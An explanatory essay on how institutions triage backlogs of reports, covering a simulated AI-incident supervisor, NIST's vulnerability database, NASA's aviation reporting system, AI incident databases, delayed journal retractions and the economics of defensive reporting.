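A body that can't judge every report has to leave some undecided. People who run safety-reporting systems have worked this way for decades, and some of them want the same for AI. They would rank the reports and judge only the top ones, check a random sample of the rest, and count them all. Investigating one complaint about a chatbot establishes what happened to one user, but a hundred similar complaints may point to a fault that one change to the product could fix, even if nobody has confirmed any of them.

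### A simulated supervisor

Cebrian and colleagues simulated how an overloaded supervisor of general-purpose AI might choose among reports. In an average month, it receives 25 reports from online communities of users, 12 from organised crowdsourcing, such as public hacking contests, and five from experts. Each report has a type, such as privacy or security, and requires some amount of staff effort. The supervisor has half the capacity needed to handle all the reports.

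Every report also gets a priority score, p = log(1 + a·d), where a is accessibility, rated from 0 to 1 by how easily people could run into the problem or exploit it, and d is the damage it could do. Cebrian and colleagues ran each of four supervisor policies 100 times over 15 simulated months: taking reports in order of arrival, picking them at random, favouring the highest scores, and favouring high scores while spreading attention across types of risk. The last column of the table shows average damage divided by average effort.

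| Policy | Average effort per report handled | Average potential damage | Damage per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 8.60 | 181 | 21 |
| Random | 8.17 | 205 | 25 |
| Priority | 11.18 | 559 | 50 |
| Diversity | 9.67 | 458 | 47 |

The average report handled under the priority policy had three times the potential damage of one handled in order of arrival. These reports also took more effort, so the supervisor would handle about a quarter fewer of them, which lowers the advantage to about 2.4 times. Spreading attention across types of risk reduced the damage addressed per unit of effort by only about 5%.

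To see how the policies differ, suppose five reports arrive in the order below, each takes a week to judge, and the supervisor has two weeks.

| Report | Type | a | d | a·d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbot reveals strangers' email addresses | Privacy | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 4.5 |
| 2. Hiring tool marks down older applicants | Bias | 0.8 | 80 | 64 | 4.2 |
| 3. Chatbot invents drug doses | Misinformation | 0.5 | 300 | 150 | 5.0 |
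| 4. Attackers can hijack an AI agent | Security | 0.3 | 1,000 | 300 | 5.7 |
| 5. Attackers can read stored chats | Security | 0.2 | 2,000 | 400 | 6.0 |

If the supervisor takes reports in order of arrival, they handle reports 1 and 2, whose products a·d total 154. Two reports picked at random would total about 402 on average. Under the priority policy, the supervisor handles reports 4 and 5, for a total of 700. If the diversity policy forbids two reports of the same type, the supervisor handles 5 and 3, for a total of 550. The email leak waits under the priority policy, and it will wait again next month if two more serious reports come in.

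The logarithm makes no difference here, because a larger product always has a larger logarithm, but it matters when reports take different amounts of effort. In the published formula, the supervisor chooses the set of reports with the highest total score within its capacity. Two reports with products of 150 score 10.0 together, while a single report with a product of 10,000 scores 9.2. If the larger report takes as long as the two smaller ones combined, the supervisor will choose the smaller ones and leave aside more than 30 times as much expected damage. Cebrian and colleagues chose the logarithm to stop extreme cases from dominating. A supervisor who wants to prevent the most harm should probably let them dominate, and rank reports by a·d divided by effort.

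### What the simulation assumes

Cebrian and colleagues found that ranking favours experts' reports and may neglect problems that ordinary users notice. Much of this follows from their inputs. They scaled potential damage by 500 for experts' reports, 200 for crowdsourced ones and 100 for those from user communities. They also assumed that users never report security problems and experts never report privacy problems. They chose these values to resemble earlier studies of each kind of reporting, but nobody has measured them at a real AI supervisor.

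The simulation also gives the supervisor each report's accessibility and damage as soon as the report arrives. A real supervisor has to estimate them from what the reporter wrote, which may be exaggerated. The less accurate the estimates, the closer ranking comes to picking reports at random.

As a check, Cebrian and colleagues ran their policies on 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations with toxic content, taken from a public collection of about a million. The priority policy again dealt with the highest-scoring cases first. The scores were based on the number of turns in each conversation and on ratings from Detoxify, a program that rates how abusive a text is. Nobody had reported these conversations as harmful or established which ones had hurt anyone. The check therefore shows that the formula can rank a large set of real conversations, but not whether the highest-ranked ones are the harmful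 ones.

They also modelled what happens when a supervisor keeps passing over the same people's reports. Each group's motivation to report rises when the supervisor handles a larger share of its reports than the group expects, and falls when the share is smaller. Suppose users expect the supervisor to handle half of their reports, but it handles only a fifth. With an invented adjustment rate of 0.2, their motivation drops by 6% a month and halves in about eleven months. In the published run, experts reported more and the other two groups reported less. Security and alignment problems became rarer, while the problems users had been reporting came back.

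This feedback is also an assumption, but it is plausible and would be hard to spot from inside the institution. When users give up, their complaints disappear from the statistics, and the supervisor may conclude that the product has improved.

### The National Vulnerability Database

In April 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, began ranking the entries in its National Vulnerability Database, which lists every published CVE. NIST's analysts used to add details to each entry, including a severity score and the products affected. Security teams' software uses these details to work out which machines need a patch. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up.

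NIST now gives priority to three kinds of flaw, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026): flaws that attackers have already used, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software such as operating systems, browsers and backup tools. The rest stay in the database under the label "lowest priority", with no date for analysis. NIST also moved its old backlog into an unscheduled category. Anyone can email to ask for an analysis, which NIST will schedule "as resources allow".

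These criteria have an advantage over a score like Cebrian's because staff can look up the answers, such as whether a flaw is on the list of exploited ones, without estimating its damage. Severity scores are much less dependable. For the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), evaluators scored vulnerabilities independently and were consistent just 12% of the time. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and that it double-checks their scores. But it has stopped routinely scoring flaws that the submitter has already scored.

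The disadvantage is that a minor flaw in a browser now ranks above a disastrous one in, say, hospital software that no federal agency uses. NIST concedes that its criteria may not catch every high-impact flaw.

Bos (2026), writing for a company that sells the missing details, measured the first results in *Two Months In*. Between 15 April and 15 June, 13,441 CVEs appeared. NIST gave priority to at most 8,342 of them and had analysed 6,759, or about half the total. That is roughly 3,400 a month, close to its pace in 2025. Ranking evidently changed which entries the analysts worked on more than how many they finished. Another 1,583 priority entries were still waiting, but about that many arrive every 12 days, so some were new.

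Priority does not guarantee quick analysis either. NIST was already putting exploited flaws first before April, but had set its analysts no deadline. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined 226 such flaws and found that 34% were analyzed more than one weekday after they joined the list of exploited flaws, a limit the inspectors had chosen themselves. Federal agencies had only two weeks to fix these flaws.

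In May the inspectors projected more than 60,000 CVEs for 2026, but the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). If priority flaws grow as fast as the rest, NIST will have to narrow its criteria again or find another way to analyse them. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August the agency asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-powered research.

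### How aviation learns from unjudged reports

Aviation's experience suggests that people will keep filing reports for decades even if nobody rules on them. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

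The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to fill this gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA had recognised that people would not trust a reporting scheme run by the body that punishes them.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff handle accounts of mistakes and hazards sent in by pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Two analysts, themselves experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They give every report a broad category and combine reports about the same event. Only some reports receive a detailed analysis, for which an analyst may telephone the reporter. Staff then remove the identifying details, add the coded account to a public database and destroy the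 original.

None of this determines who was at fault. When a report describes a hazard, the analysts alert an organisation that can deal with it, and that organisation decides whether the hazard is real. NASA has no power to make it act. After one alert, Los Angeles airport replied that its markings met the standards, but that it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. In another case, Charlotte's airport concluded that a controller had given a crew the wrong instructions.

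NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) states that the system has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert are still useful. Researchers search the database, a monthly newsletter prints extracts so other crews can learn from them, and NASA credits the reports with contributing to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule. NASA also admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

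The FAA won't use a qualifying report to discipline the person who sent it (NASA, 2021). If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence as long as they sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must also have been unintentional and not involve a crime or an accident, and the person must have had no other violation in the previous five years. NASA returns the slip with the reporter's name on it as proof of the report.

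The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. This growth is some evidence against the discouragement that Cebrian and colleagues modelled. Aviation reporters have seldom had a detailed analysis of their reports, let alone a ruling, but they have had protection and a newsletter that shows someone reads the reports. A supervisor that passes over most of its reports might therefore keep its reporters if it gave them similar reasons to continue.

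The method still takes a lot of skilled labour. In 2023 the system received 408 reports per working day, and two analysts read each one, which makes more than 800 readings a day. Staff also cannot reopen a case, because they destroy the originals.

### What AI incident databases can and cannot copy

The best-known AI databases do some of the same work. Members of the public send news stories to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group together those about the same event. By September 2023 they had linked 2,813 reports to 547 incidents (Dixon and Frase, 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*). AIAAIC, an independent repository, also relies on media reports, which its editors assess for relevance, impact, credibility and volume. The two databases classify harms differently, so researchers can't easily combine their records.

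Even so, researchers can learn from the cases as a group. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children. The harms occurred most often alongside misuse, weak governance or a badly chosen setting, and less often alongside defects in the AI model. In one typical case, Spanish students used a commercial app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The girls had never used the app, so checking its users' ages would not have protected them. Without ruling on any of the 1,331 cases, a regulator could conclude that it should also look at what such apps will produce.

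The databases lack the inside sources that aviation has. A pilot reports what happened in the cockpit, whereas a news story about an AI system usually comes from outside the company that built it. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but eight years on, few have. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* explains that companies stay silent because they may have to hand a detailed record of a harm to people who are suing them, and because courts increasingly treat software as a product whose maker can be liable for defects.

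Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes. McGregor advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That could make one company's products safer, but its competitors would learn nothing, much as other airlines learned nothing from the near miss in 1974. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because there is already a tradition of sharing those. Legal duties to report, such as those in the EU and California, differ from aviation's system, which offers protection in return for reports.

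Near misses are largely absent too. In 2025 a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The incident made the news, but if a guard had looked at the screen and dismissed the alarm, probably no journalist would have heard about it, even though the lesson about the detector would have been the same.

### Which harms get recorded

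Before an AI harm enters one of these databases, someone has to notice it, realise AI was involved and tell somebody else. A journalist then has to find it newsworthy, and an editor has to see the story and accept it. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built on news favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widely spread harms.

These filters can make the smaller of two problems look larger. Suppose faulty software wrongly rejects 10,000 job applicants. If 5% find out that software made the decision, 10% of those complain and 1% of complaints reach the news, the expected number of records is 0.5. Suppose also that self-driving cars cause 50 crashes. If investigators trace 80% of them to the software and half of those make the news, the expected number is 20. The database would contain 40 times as many crashes as rejections, although there were 200 times as many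 rejections.

Of the incidents that Jiao and colleagues studied, 86% came from the OECD's monitor, 11% from AIAAIC and 4% from the AI Incident Database. Their findings about which harms are common therefore depend heavily on what the OECD's monitor picks up.

Aviation's larger and better-informed collection has the same weakness. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often mistake the reports for a valid statistical sample. Annual reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, not because flying became that much safer.

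Mengesha and colleagues propose drawing some conclusions from such records by estimating how fast a harm and people's exposure to it are growing, then comparing the two. If recorded harm doubles while use of a product triples, harm per use has fallen by a third. An analyst could then say that the problem is easing without knowing its true size, provided that people keep reporting about the same share of harms. That share can change suddenly, for instance after a famous lawsuit. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no answer when the top of an estimate's plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom.

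### What victims are owed

The strongest objection to ranking and counting reports is that some people need a decision on their own case. The student whom police handcuffed may want an apology, a corrected record or compensation. A chart of false alarms might protect other students in the future, but it would provide none of these. Companies also have a grievance if a public count includes accusations that nobody has checked and they have had no chance to answer.

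Aviation's reporting system mostly handles errors and hazards that have not yet hurt anyone, so few of the people who file reports are waiting for redress. The immunity it offers them does not cover accidents or crimes. When people die, as on Flight 514, a separate agency investigates, so victims are not left with only a count of reports. Many people who report a chatbot or a hiring tool, however, have already been harmed. An AI regulator could ask people at the outset whether they want a ruling or only want to warn others, and simply count the warnings. This would do little to shorten the queue if most people asked for a ruling.

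Unverified counts can also mislead the institution that keeps them. Anyone who judged curl's security in 2025 by the number of reports, most of them wrong, would have thought it was rapidly getting worse. Counts are easy to manipulate too, because a competitor or an angry customer can have a language model write hundreds of complaints.

### Checking a random sample

Supporters reply that a body can correct its counts by properly investigating a few reports, as long as it picks them at random. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 reports in a year, investigates 400 at random and confirms 120, or 30%. It can then estimate that about 3,000 reports are true. The margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so the real number is probably between 2,550 and 3,450.

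That margin depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. If language models raised the intake to a million reports, 400 investigations would still be enough to estimate the share of true reports to within about 4.5 points. Sampling is therefore unusually well suited to large volumes of machine-written reports, because the number of investigations needed doesn't grow with the number of reports. The regulator would need a fresh sample every few months, since the share of true reports can change quickly. Separate samples of reports from users and experts would also show whose reports lead to serious findings, which Cebrian and colleagues had to assume.

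The accuracy of the estimate depends on the investigators' judgement. Jiao and colleagues had two people label each incident and measured their agreement on a random 150. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 is the usual minimum for firm conclusions, the labellers scored 0.73 on the type of harm and 0.67 on what had gone wrong. If investigators disagree that often about whether reports are true, the corrected count will depend on who did the checking.

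A random sample is also poor at finding rare disasters. If ten of the 10,000 reports concern something catastrophic, a sample of 400 will miss all ten about two times in three. To find such cases, the regulator needs to rank the reports. It could investigate the 200 highest-ranked reports and a random 200 of the remaining 9,800. If two of the random ones proved grave, it would estimate that about 98 of the lower-ranked reports were grave. With so few cases, the true figure could be from a dozen to about 350, but the regulator would know that it had ranked some grave cases too low. NIST has no such check on its lowest-priority entries, and will mostly learn of a mistake when a user writes in or an attacker exploits the flaw.

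Sampling reports can't reveal harms that nobody reported. To estimate those, someone has to sample an AI system's conversations or the people it affects, as the clinicians did when they read 600 randomly chosen chats with Ash. Usually only the company that runs a chatbot can do that, unless it gives outsiders access.

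## Where the views part: is the shortage one of staff or of will?

Most proposals for clearing a backlog assume the institution wants to reach decisions. If it lacks only staff, money for staff should shrink the queue. But a decision can hurt some institutions, for instance if a finding of fault would embarrass them or get them sued, and extra money may then change very little.

Suppose it would cost a publisher $2,000 to check a suspect paper and $1,000 in lost goodwill to ignore the complaint. A grant covering most of the check would get the paper judged. Now suppose the publisher also expects a retraction to cost it $10,000 in legal fees and embarrassment. Even if someone else pays for the whole check, the publisher saves $9,000 by ignoring the complaint. To get a decision, someone would have to make ignoring complaints more expensive or make retraction safer.

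Scientific publishing is a good place to look for whether staff or will is lacking, because the largest academic publishers are profitable companies, unlike volunteer software maintainers, who lack time and money. Many complaints also reach these publishers with evidence attached, such as identical patient data in two papers, and the remedy is usually a short notice on a web page.

### From comment to retraction

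PubPeer, a public site for comments on published papers, opened in 2012 and lets people post anonymously. A comment there is only a flag until someone reports it to the journal or the journal's staff read it. The editor then asks the authors for an explanation. The journal can correct or retract the paper, or publish an expression of concern to warn readers while the matter is open. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity to which many journals belong, sets guidelines for these steps.

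In *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023) sorted 17,244 papers discussed on PubPeer by the kind of comment they received. Commenters alleged errors, manipulation or publishing fraud in 14,290 of them, and journals issued a notice on 21.5% of those. The Journal of Biological Chemistry acted on 38% of its flagged papers and Oncotarget on 13%.

Nobody checked whether the comments were right, and some editors may never have seen them, so journals did not necessarily ignore four valid complaints in five. The data also end in January 2020, when many cases were still open. Retractions came about 541 days after the first comment. After allowing for such delays, Ortega and Delgado-Quirós estimated that journals would eventually act on 34% of the criticised papers from 2019.

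*The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), by the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, examines 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals retracted or withdrew between 2021 and 2025. PubPeer users had commented on 58% of them beforehand, so commenters evidently often spot serious problems before journals act. The sample can't show how often commenters are right, because it leaves out criticised papers that no journal retracted. Bishop estimates that one employee could read each day's new comments in about 40 minutes. A publisher can therefore hardly blame a lack of staff for not knowing about the comments, although checking the claims in them takes far longer.

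### The 38-month wait

Between November 2017 and April 2024, Shivantha, Au and colleagues wrote to 206 journals about 891 papers, explaining their concerns in detail and writing again if they heard nothing (*Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, 2025). By the end, the journals had decided 263 cases, or 30%. They retracted 152 papers, put expressions of concern on 75, corrected six and took no action on 30.

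The estimated median time to a decision was 38 months. This estimate comes from a Kaplan–Meier curve, a method that includes cases still awaiting a decision. A paper that has waited 20 months so far, for example, counts as undecided for those 20 months. A draft of the same study, *Publishers' Post-Publication Response on Concerns Regarding False Data in Clinical Research* (2024), gave a median of 16 months, probably because it left out the open cases.

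| Publisher | Papers flagged | Share decided | Median months to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 204 | 30% | 42 |
| Taylor & Francis | 170 | 41% | 28 |
| Springer | 154 | 33% | 25 |
| Wiley Blackwell | 125 | 30% | 34 |
| Wolters Kluwer | 45 | 49% | 18 |
| Karger | 9 | 78% | 7 |

Money alone does not explain these differences. One Taylor & Francis journal on contraception settled 19 of its 24 cases and retracted 18 papers, while Elsevier's journal *Contraception* settled none of its 11. The average journal received only four or five of these complaints in six and a half years, although other critics will have sent additional ones.

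The complainants also chose the papers and judged the results, and three-quarters of the papers came from Egypt, so the figures may not hold for other fields or countries. Journals confirmed serious problems in 86% of the cases they decided. That share could be lower among the open cases if editors settled the obvious ones first, but Shivantha and colleagues doubt it because some simple cases are still open.

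### When someone has already established the fault

Yoshihiro Sato, a neurologist, and Jun Iwamoto, an orthopaedic surgeon, published 300 papers together or separately, many of them on osteoporosis. Sato admitted in 2016 to fabricating data. In *Ten years later* (2023), Grey, Avenell and Bolland describe raising concerns about 292 of the papers between 2013 and 2020. Science's *Whistleblowers flagged 300 scientific papers for retraction. Many journals ghosted them* (2024) puts the number of journals at 78.

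By April 2023, journals had retracted 121 of the 300 papers, issued expressions of concern for 12 and corrected three. Grey and colleagues found no sign that publishers had assessed another 107, although 75 of these belonged to publishers that had already retracted other work by the same group. Some journals dealt with every paper. *Neurology*, for example, retracted all eight it had published. The *Journal of Orthopaedic Science* acted on none of its 20.

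The clearest evidence against a simple lack of staff comes from Elsevier's *Journal of the Neurological Sciences*. Retraction Watch's *COPE threatens Elsevier journal with sanctions for clear breakdown before seven retractions* (2024) reports that in June 2020 Elsevier told COPE it would retract ten of the pair's papers and had already tried to reach all the authors. Three years later it had retracted none. COPE threatened sanctions in July 2023, and in December the journal retracted seven of them, with notices that copied COPE's summary of the concerns. According to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal COPE threatened with sanctions will retract four more articles* (2024), Elsevier agreed to retract the other three within weeks of press coverage.

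By June 2020 the only work left was to publish some short notices, so a shortage of investigators can't explain the wait. Elsevier may have mislaid the case rather than avoided it, since COPE found a breakdown in the journal's procedures or in its communication with the publisher. But if it did, it evidently faced few consequences for mislaying ten decisions for three years.

The causes are more mixed in a case from the University of Maryland, Baltimore. The university investigated the laboratory of Richard Eckert, a former department chair, and found fabricated and falsified data. In 2021 it wrote to seven journals about 11 papers. More than three years later, Retraction Watch found that journals had published notices on five and taken no visible action on the other six.

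The editor of the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* had promised action on three papers the same day, but the data manager handling them later left and the cases stayed open. That looks like a real staff shortage, and the journal had the highest response rate of the ten that Ortega and Delgado-Quirós compared. *Oncotarget* said it had no record of the university contacting it, although Retraction Watch had a copy of the letter. Wiley hired outside experts for another paper, but they could not tell whether its authors had made an honest error. Wiley asked for more evidence, but the university said it could not provide any because of confidentiality.

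### What a journal risks by deciding

Authors sometimes threaten to sue. Retraction Watch's *High-profile ob-gyn accused of duplicating data threatens to sue critic* (2024) describes one such threat against a critic, and a journal that retracts a paper is an even more obvious target. Littell et al. (2024), in *Correcting the scientific record on abortion and mental health outcomes*, argue that journals should resist such threats because most are likely to be baseless, and cite the failure of claims against a retraction by *Frontiers in Psychology*. But even a journal that wins in court spends money it could have saved by leaving the paper alone.

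A retraction also shows publicly that a journal's own checks failed, and the editor may be personally involved. A Polish sports journal agreed to correct papers by its editor-in-chief that cited non-existent works only after reporters asked about them, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. Universities face the same conflict of interest. Two of the universities that investigated Sato and Iwamoto publish journals that had printed 29 of the pair's papers, and Grey and colleagues found no sign that those journals had assessed 26 of them.

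Reputation can push a publisher to act when a scandal is already costing it money. According to a news report quoted in Hot Air's *Fake Science Leads to Massive Cull of Science Journals* (2024), Wiley retracted more than 11,300 papers in two years after large-scale fraud in some of its journals. Wiley evidently found the staff for these retractions, though retracting papers in batches is easier than judging them one by one.

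Journals and universities also wait for each other. COPE advises editors to wait for a university's findings. *Cooperation & Liaison between Universities & Editors (CLUE)*, a set of recommendations on such cases, explains that a journal runs less risk of being sued if it can quote an official report. Editors of the *Journal of Bone and Mineral Metabolism* recommended retracting 11 Sato–Iwamoto papers. The journal's publisher, Springer Nature, retracted one and declined to retract the rest because no university had finished investigating them. Iwamoto's university did not answer the journal's inquiries, and one of the editors told *Science* that they were stuck.

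It is also doubtful that journals should wait for a university's verdict. Universities recommended no action on 84 of the pair's papers that publishers also assessed, but the publishers retracted 58 of them anyway. Grey and colleagues think this is partly because universities ask whether an employee committed misconduct, while journals ask whether the paper is reliable, and a paper can be unreliable even if nobody can prove who falsified it.

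Neither side has a binding deadline. Shivantha and colleagues note that COPE's guidelines contain no time limits. A British parliamentary committee recommended in 2023 that publishers respond within two months, but only 13% of the 891 cases had a decision within a year.

The penalties for silence are mild too. COPE can send a private warning, put a journal on probation and finally expel it. In the Elsevier case, it took three years to reach the warning. Bolland, Avenell and colleagues (2018), in *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry*, tested whether journals would give more information to a journalist than to academics. They randomly assigned 12 journals with suspect trials to receive emails from one or the other. Ten journals replied, none very usefully, and the journalist learned less than the academics did. Over the next five months, the journals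 retracted one of the 23 trials. With only 12 journals, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and private emails are a weaker threat than a published story.

A journal doesn't even lose citations by waiting to act on a flagged paper. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* describes 172 clinical trials by one nutrition researcher that critics had flagged in 2019. Journals had retracted 23, attached some other notice to 79 and left 70 unmarked. Other scientists went on citing the marked and unmarked papers at about the same rate. The notices appeared an average of five years after publication, when the trials were probably already in reviews and databases.

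### What AI screening adds

AI tools now find problems in papers that nobody had complained about. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers with help from AI and found over 4,000 references to nonexistent works in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with such references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. A headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested in November that fabricated references may be dying out, but the existing ones will stay in the literature until someone corrects them.

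Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the 2,810 papers when the audit ended in February. This is weak evidence about their willingness to act, because many may not have known about the false references. The remedy is also disputed. Two former editors of medical journals want every affected paper retracted, arguing that authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Topaz would retract only those whose conclusions rely on the false references, and points out that 91% of the papers had just one or two.

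Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns submissions with suspect references to their authors and usually rejects the worst, and PLOS was exploring automatic checks across its journals. Both responses focus on checking references, which software does easily. Rejecting a submission is also easier for a publisher than retracting a paper, because retraction means admitting a mistake.

Some AI tools flag too many problems for their flags to guide action. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that looked for objective errors in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. It flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. An editor who opened a case for each flagged paper would have to investigate almost every paper. For triage, it is more useful to count only papers with an error that might change how readers interpret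 the results, which was about 31% of NeurIPS papers and 24% of ICLR papers.

程 also reports on an American company that used AI agents to re-run work presented as talks at the 2026 ICML conference. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. Some failures had innocent causes, such as outdated software or AI models that were no longer available. Others were harder to excuse. One paper's selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. The AI platforms Hugging Face and AlphaXiv have since invited researchers to check other ICML papers with coding agents.

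Even a willing publisher would run short of staff at this scale. Lacsina reports in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* that a screening tool found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, in about 250,000 cancer studies. At one working day per study, about 1,100 people would need a year to check them all.

Small-scale checking by specialists avoids this problem. The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in familiar fields. The AI flagged five papers, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and all five contained real mistakes. Yet Castillo-Ramirez notes that mathematicians rarely correct such mistakes in public, even when specialists know about them. In those cases, someone has already done the checking but nobody has published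 a correction.

### The publishers' defence

Publishers reply that a retraction can ruin a career, so authors must have time to answer. Some of the Sato–Iwamoto papers were more than 20 years old, and records from that time are hard to find. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's director of research integrity, told Science that the company should have acted faster on the papers it did retract. He also said it gives priority to "valid, specific, and actionable" concerns, and that a complaint about implausibly high output ranked low. Grey answered that the critics had found other flaws in those papers.

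The outcomes support some of this caution. Of Shivantha and colleagues' 263 decided cases, 36 ended in a correction or no action. If journals had retracted every paper on receiving the complaint, about one retraction in seven would have been too harsh by the journals' own later judgement. Journals can also be too lenient. Retraction Watch's *Wiley journal retracts two papers it said were fine* (2024) describes a journal that dismissed a critic's concerns and then reversed itself years later. Wiley said it had reopened some older cases whose outcome was uncertain, but the critic said the journal had never mentioned any uncertainty.

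Fairness is a good reason to delay a retraction, but not to leave readers unwarned. An expression of concern warns them without declaring the authors guilty, and the journal can withdraw it if the authors produce sound data. Publishers can issue many such notices when they choose. *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance* reports 270 expressions of concern and 64 retractions for papers from a single French research institute. In one of those cases, PLOS editors retracted a paper after finding that the institute's explanation did not resolve their concerns.

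### Evidence that would settle it

The two explanations predict different things, and publishers hold most of the records needed to test them.

| What to measure | If staff are short | If deciding is too costly |
|---|---|---|
| Where cases wait longest | Before anyone opens them | After someone has reached a conclusion |
| Which cases wait longest | Those that need the most work | Those that bring legal threats or embarrassment |
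| Effect of more investigators | Total decisions rise | Total decisions barely change |
| Effect of outside pressure | One case jumps ahead and others wait longer | Total decisions rise |

Elsevier's ten retractions were delayed after the decision to retract, which fits the right-hand column. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry*'s three cases stalled when an employee left, which fits the left-hand column. The effect of COPE's threat is harder to judge. Elsevier retracted seven papers within five months of it, but if the same staff set aside seven other cases to do so, the threat only changed which cases were handled first. To tell, outsiders would need the total number of decisions before and after the threat.

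Even good records could not fully separate a shortage of staff from a shortage of will, because a publisher decides how many investigators to employ. A publisher that can afford more but leaves its integrity office overloaded for years has chosen to be short of staff. Hiring would still help, but the publisher may have no reason to pay for it until delay becomes expensive.

An experiment could measure how much each remedy adds. Researchers would randomly assign journals to four groups. A funder would pay for investigators at the first group, COPE would impose a two-month deadline on the second, the third would get both, and the fourth would get neither. If the money worked by itself, staff were the main shortage. If it worked only with the deadline, the journals had lacked a reason to use the money. The researchers should count every reasoned decision, including those that clear the authors,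 so that journals do not gain by retracting sound papers to meet the deadline.

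## Where the views part: do duties to report inform the judge or bury the judge?

Scientific journals lose little by ignoring a complaint, but the law can punish banks and online platforms for staying silent about a suspected crime. It seldom punishes them for reporting one that never happened, so they have a reason to send doubtful reports, a practice called defensive reporting. Supporters of legal duties to report argue that they bring in cases nobody would volunteer. Critics reply that the true cases are hard to find among the reports that companies file to protect themselves.

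### The crying-wolf model

The economist Előd Takáts (2006) formalised the critics' argument in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, which models the reports that banks file on customers they suspect of money laundering. Investigators can't examine every payment, so they use the reports to choose which ones to examine. A bank is fined if it fails to report a payment that turns out to be laundering, but not if it reports a legitimate one. Takáts also assumes that a short report can't convey how suspicious the bank was, so all reports look alike to investigators.

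Suppose one payment in ten is laundering and the bank's checks are right 90% of the time. Then half of the payments that look suspicious are laundering, compared with 1.2% of those that look clean. If the bank reports only suspicious payments, an investigator who opens a report has an even chance of finding a crime. If it reports every payment, the chance falls to one in ten, the same as if the investigator had picked a payment at random.

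The bank's choice depends on its costs. Suppose it costs $9 to check a payment and $100 to file a report, and investigators uncover 5% of the laundering that the bank doesn't report. Not reporting a clean-looking payment then costs the bank, on average, 1.2% of 5% of the fine. If that is more than $100, reporting the payment is cheaper.

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Share of reports that are right |
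|---|---|---|
| Below $6,000 | Checks nothing and reports nothing | No reports |
| $6,000 to $164,000 | Reports suspicious payments | 50% |
| Above $164,000 | Reports every payment | 10% |

As fines rise, prosecutions therefore increase at first and then fall back to where they started. Takáts shows that very high fines are worse than none, because banks then pay for checks and reports that nobody learns from. If suspicion came in many degrees instead of two, a rising fine would gradually lower the bank's threshold for reporting, as the cost rule implies for a bank that counts only its own losses.

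The fine at which the bank starts reporting everything also depends on how much unreported laundering investigators uncover and how much a report costs to file. If investigators doubled the share they uncover to 10%, the bank would report everything once the fine passed $82,000. Takáts therefore argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, since governments put more effort into investigating more harmful crimes. If detection stayed the same but a language model cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the bank would report everything once the fine passed $16,400.

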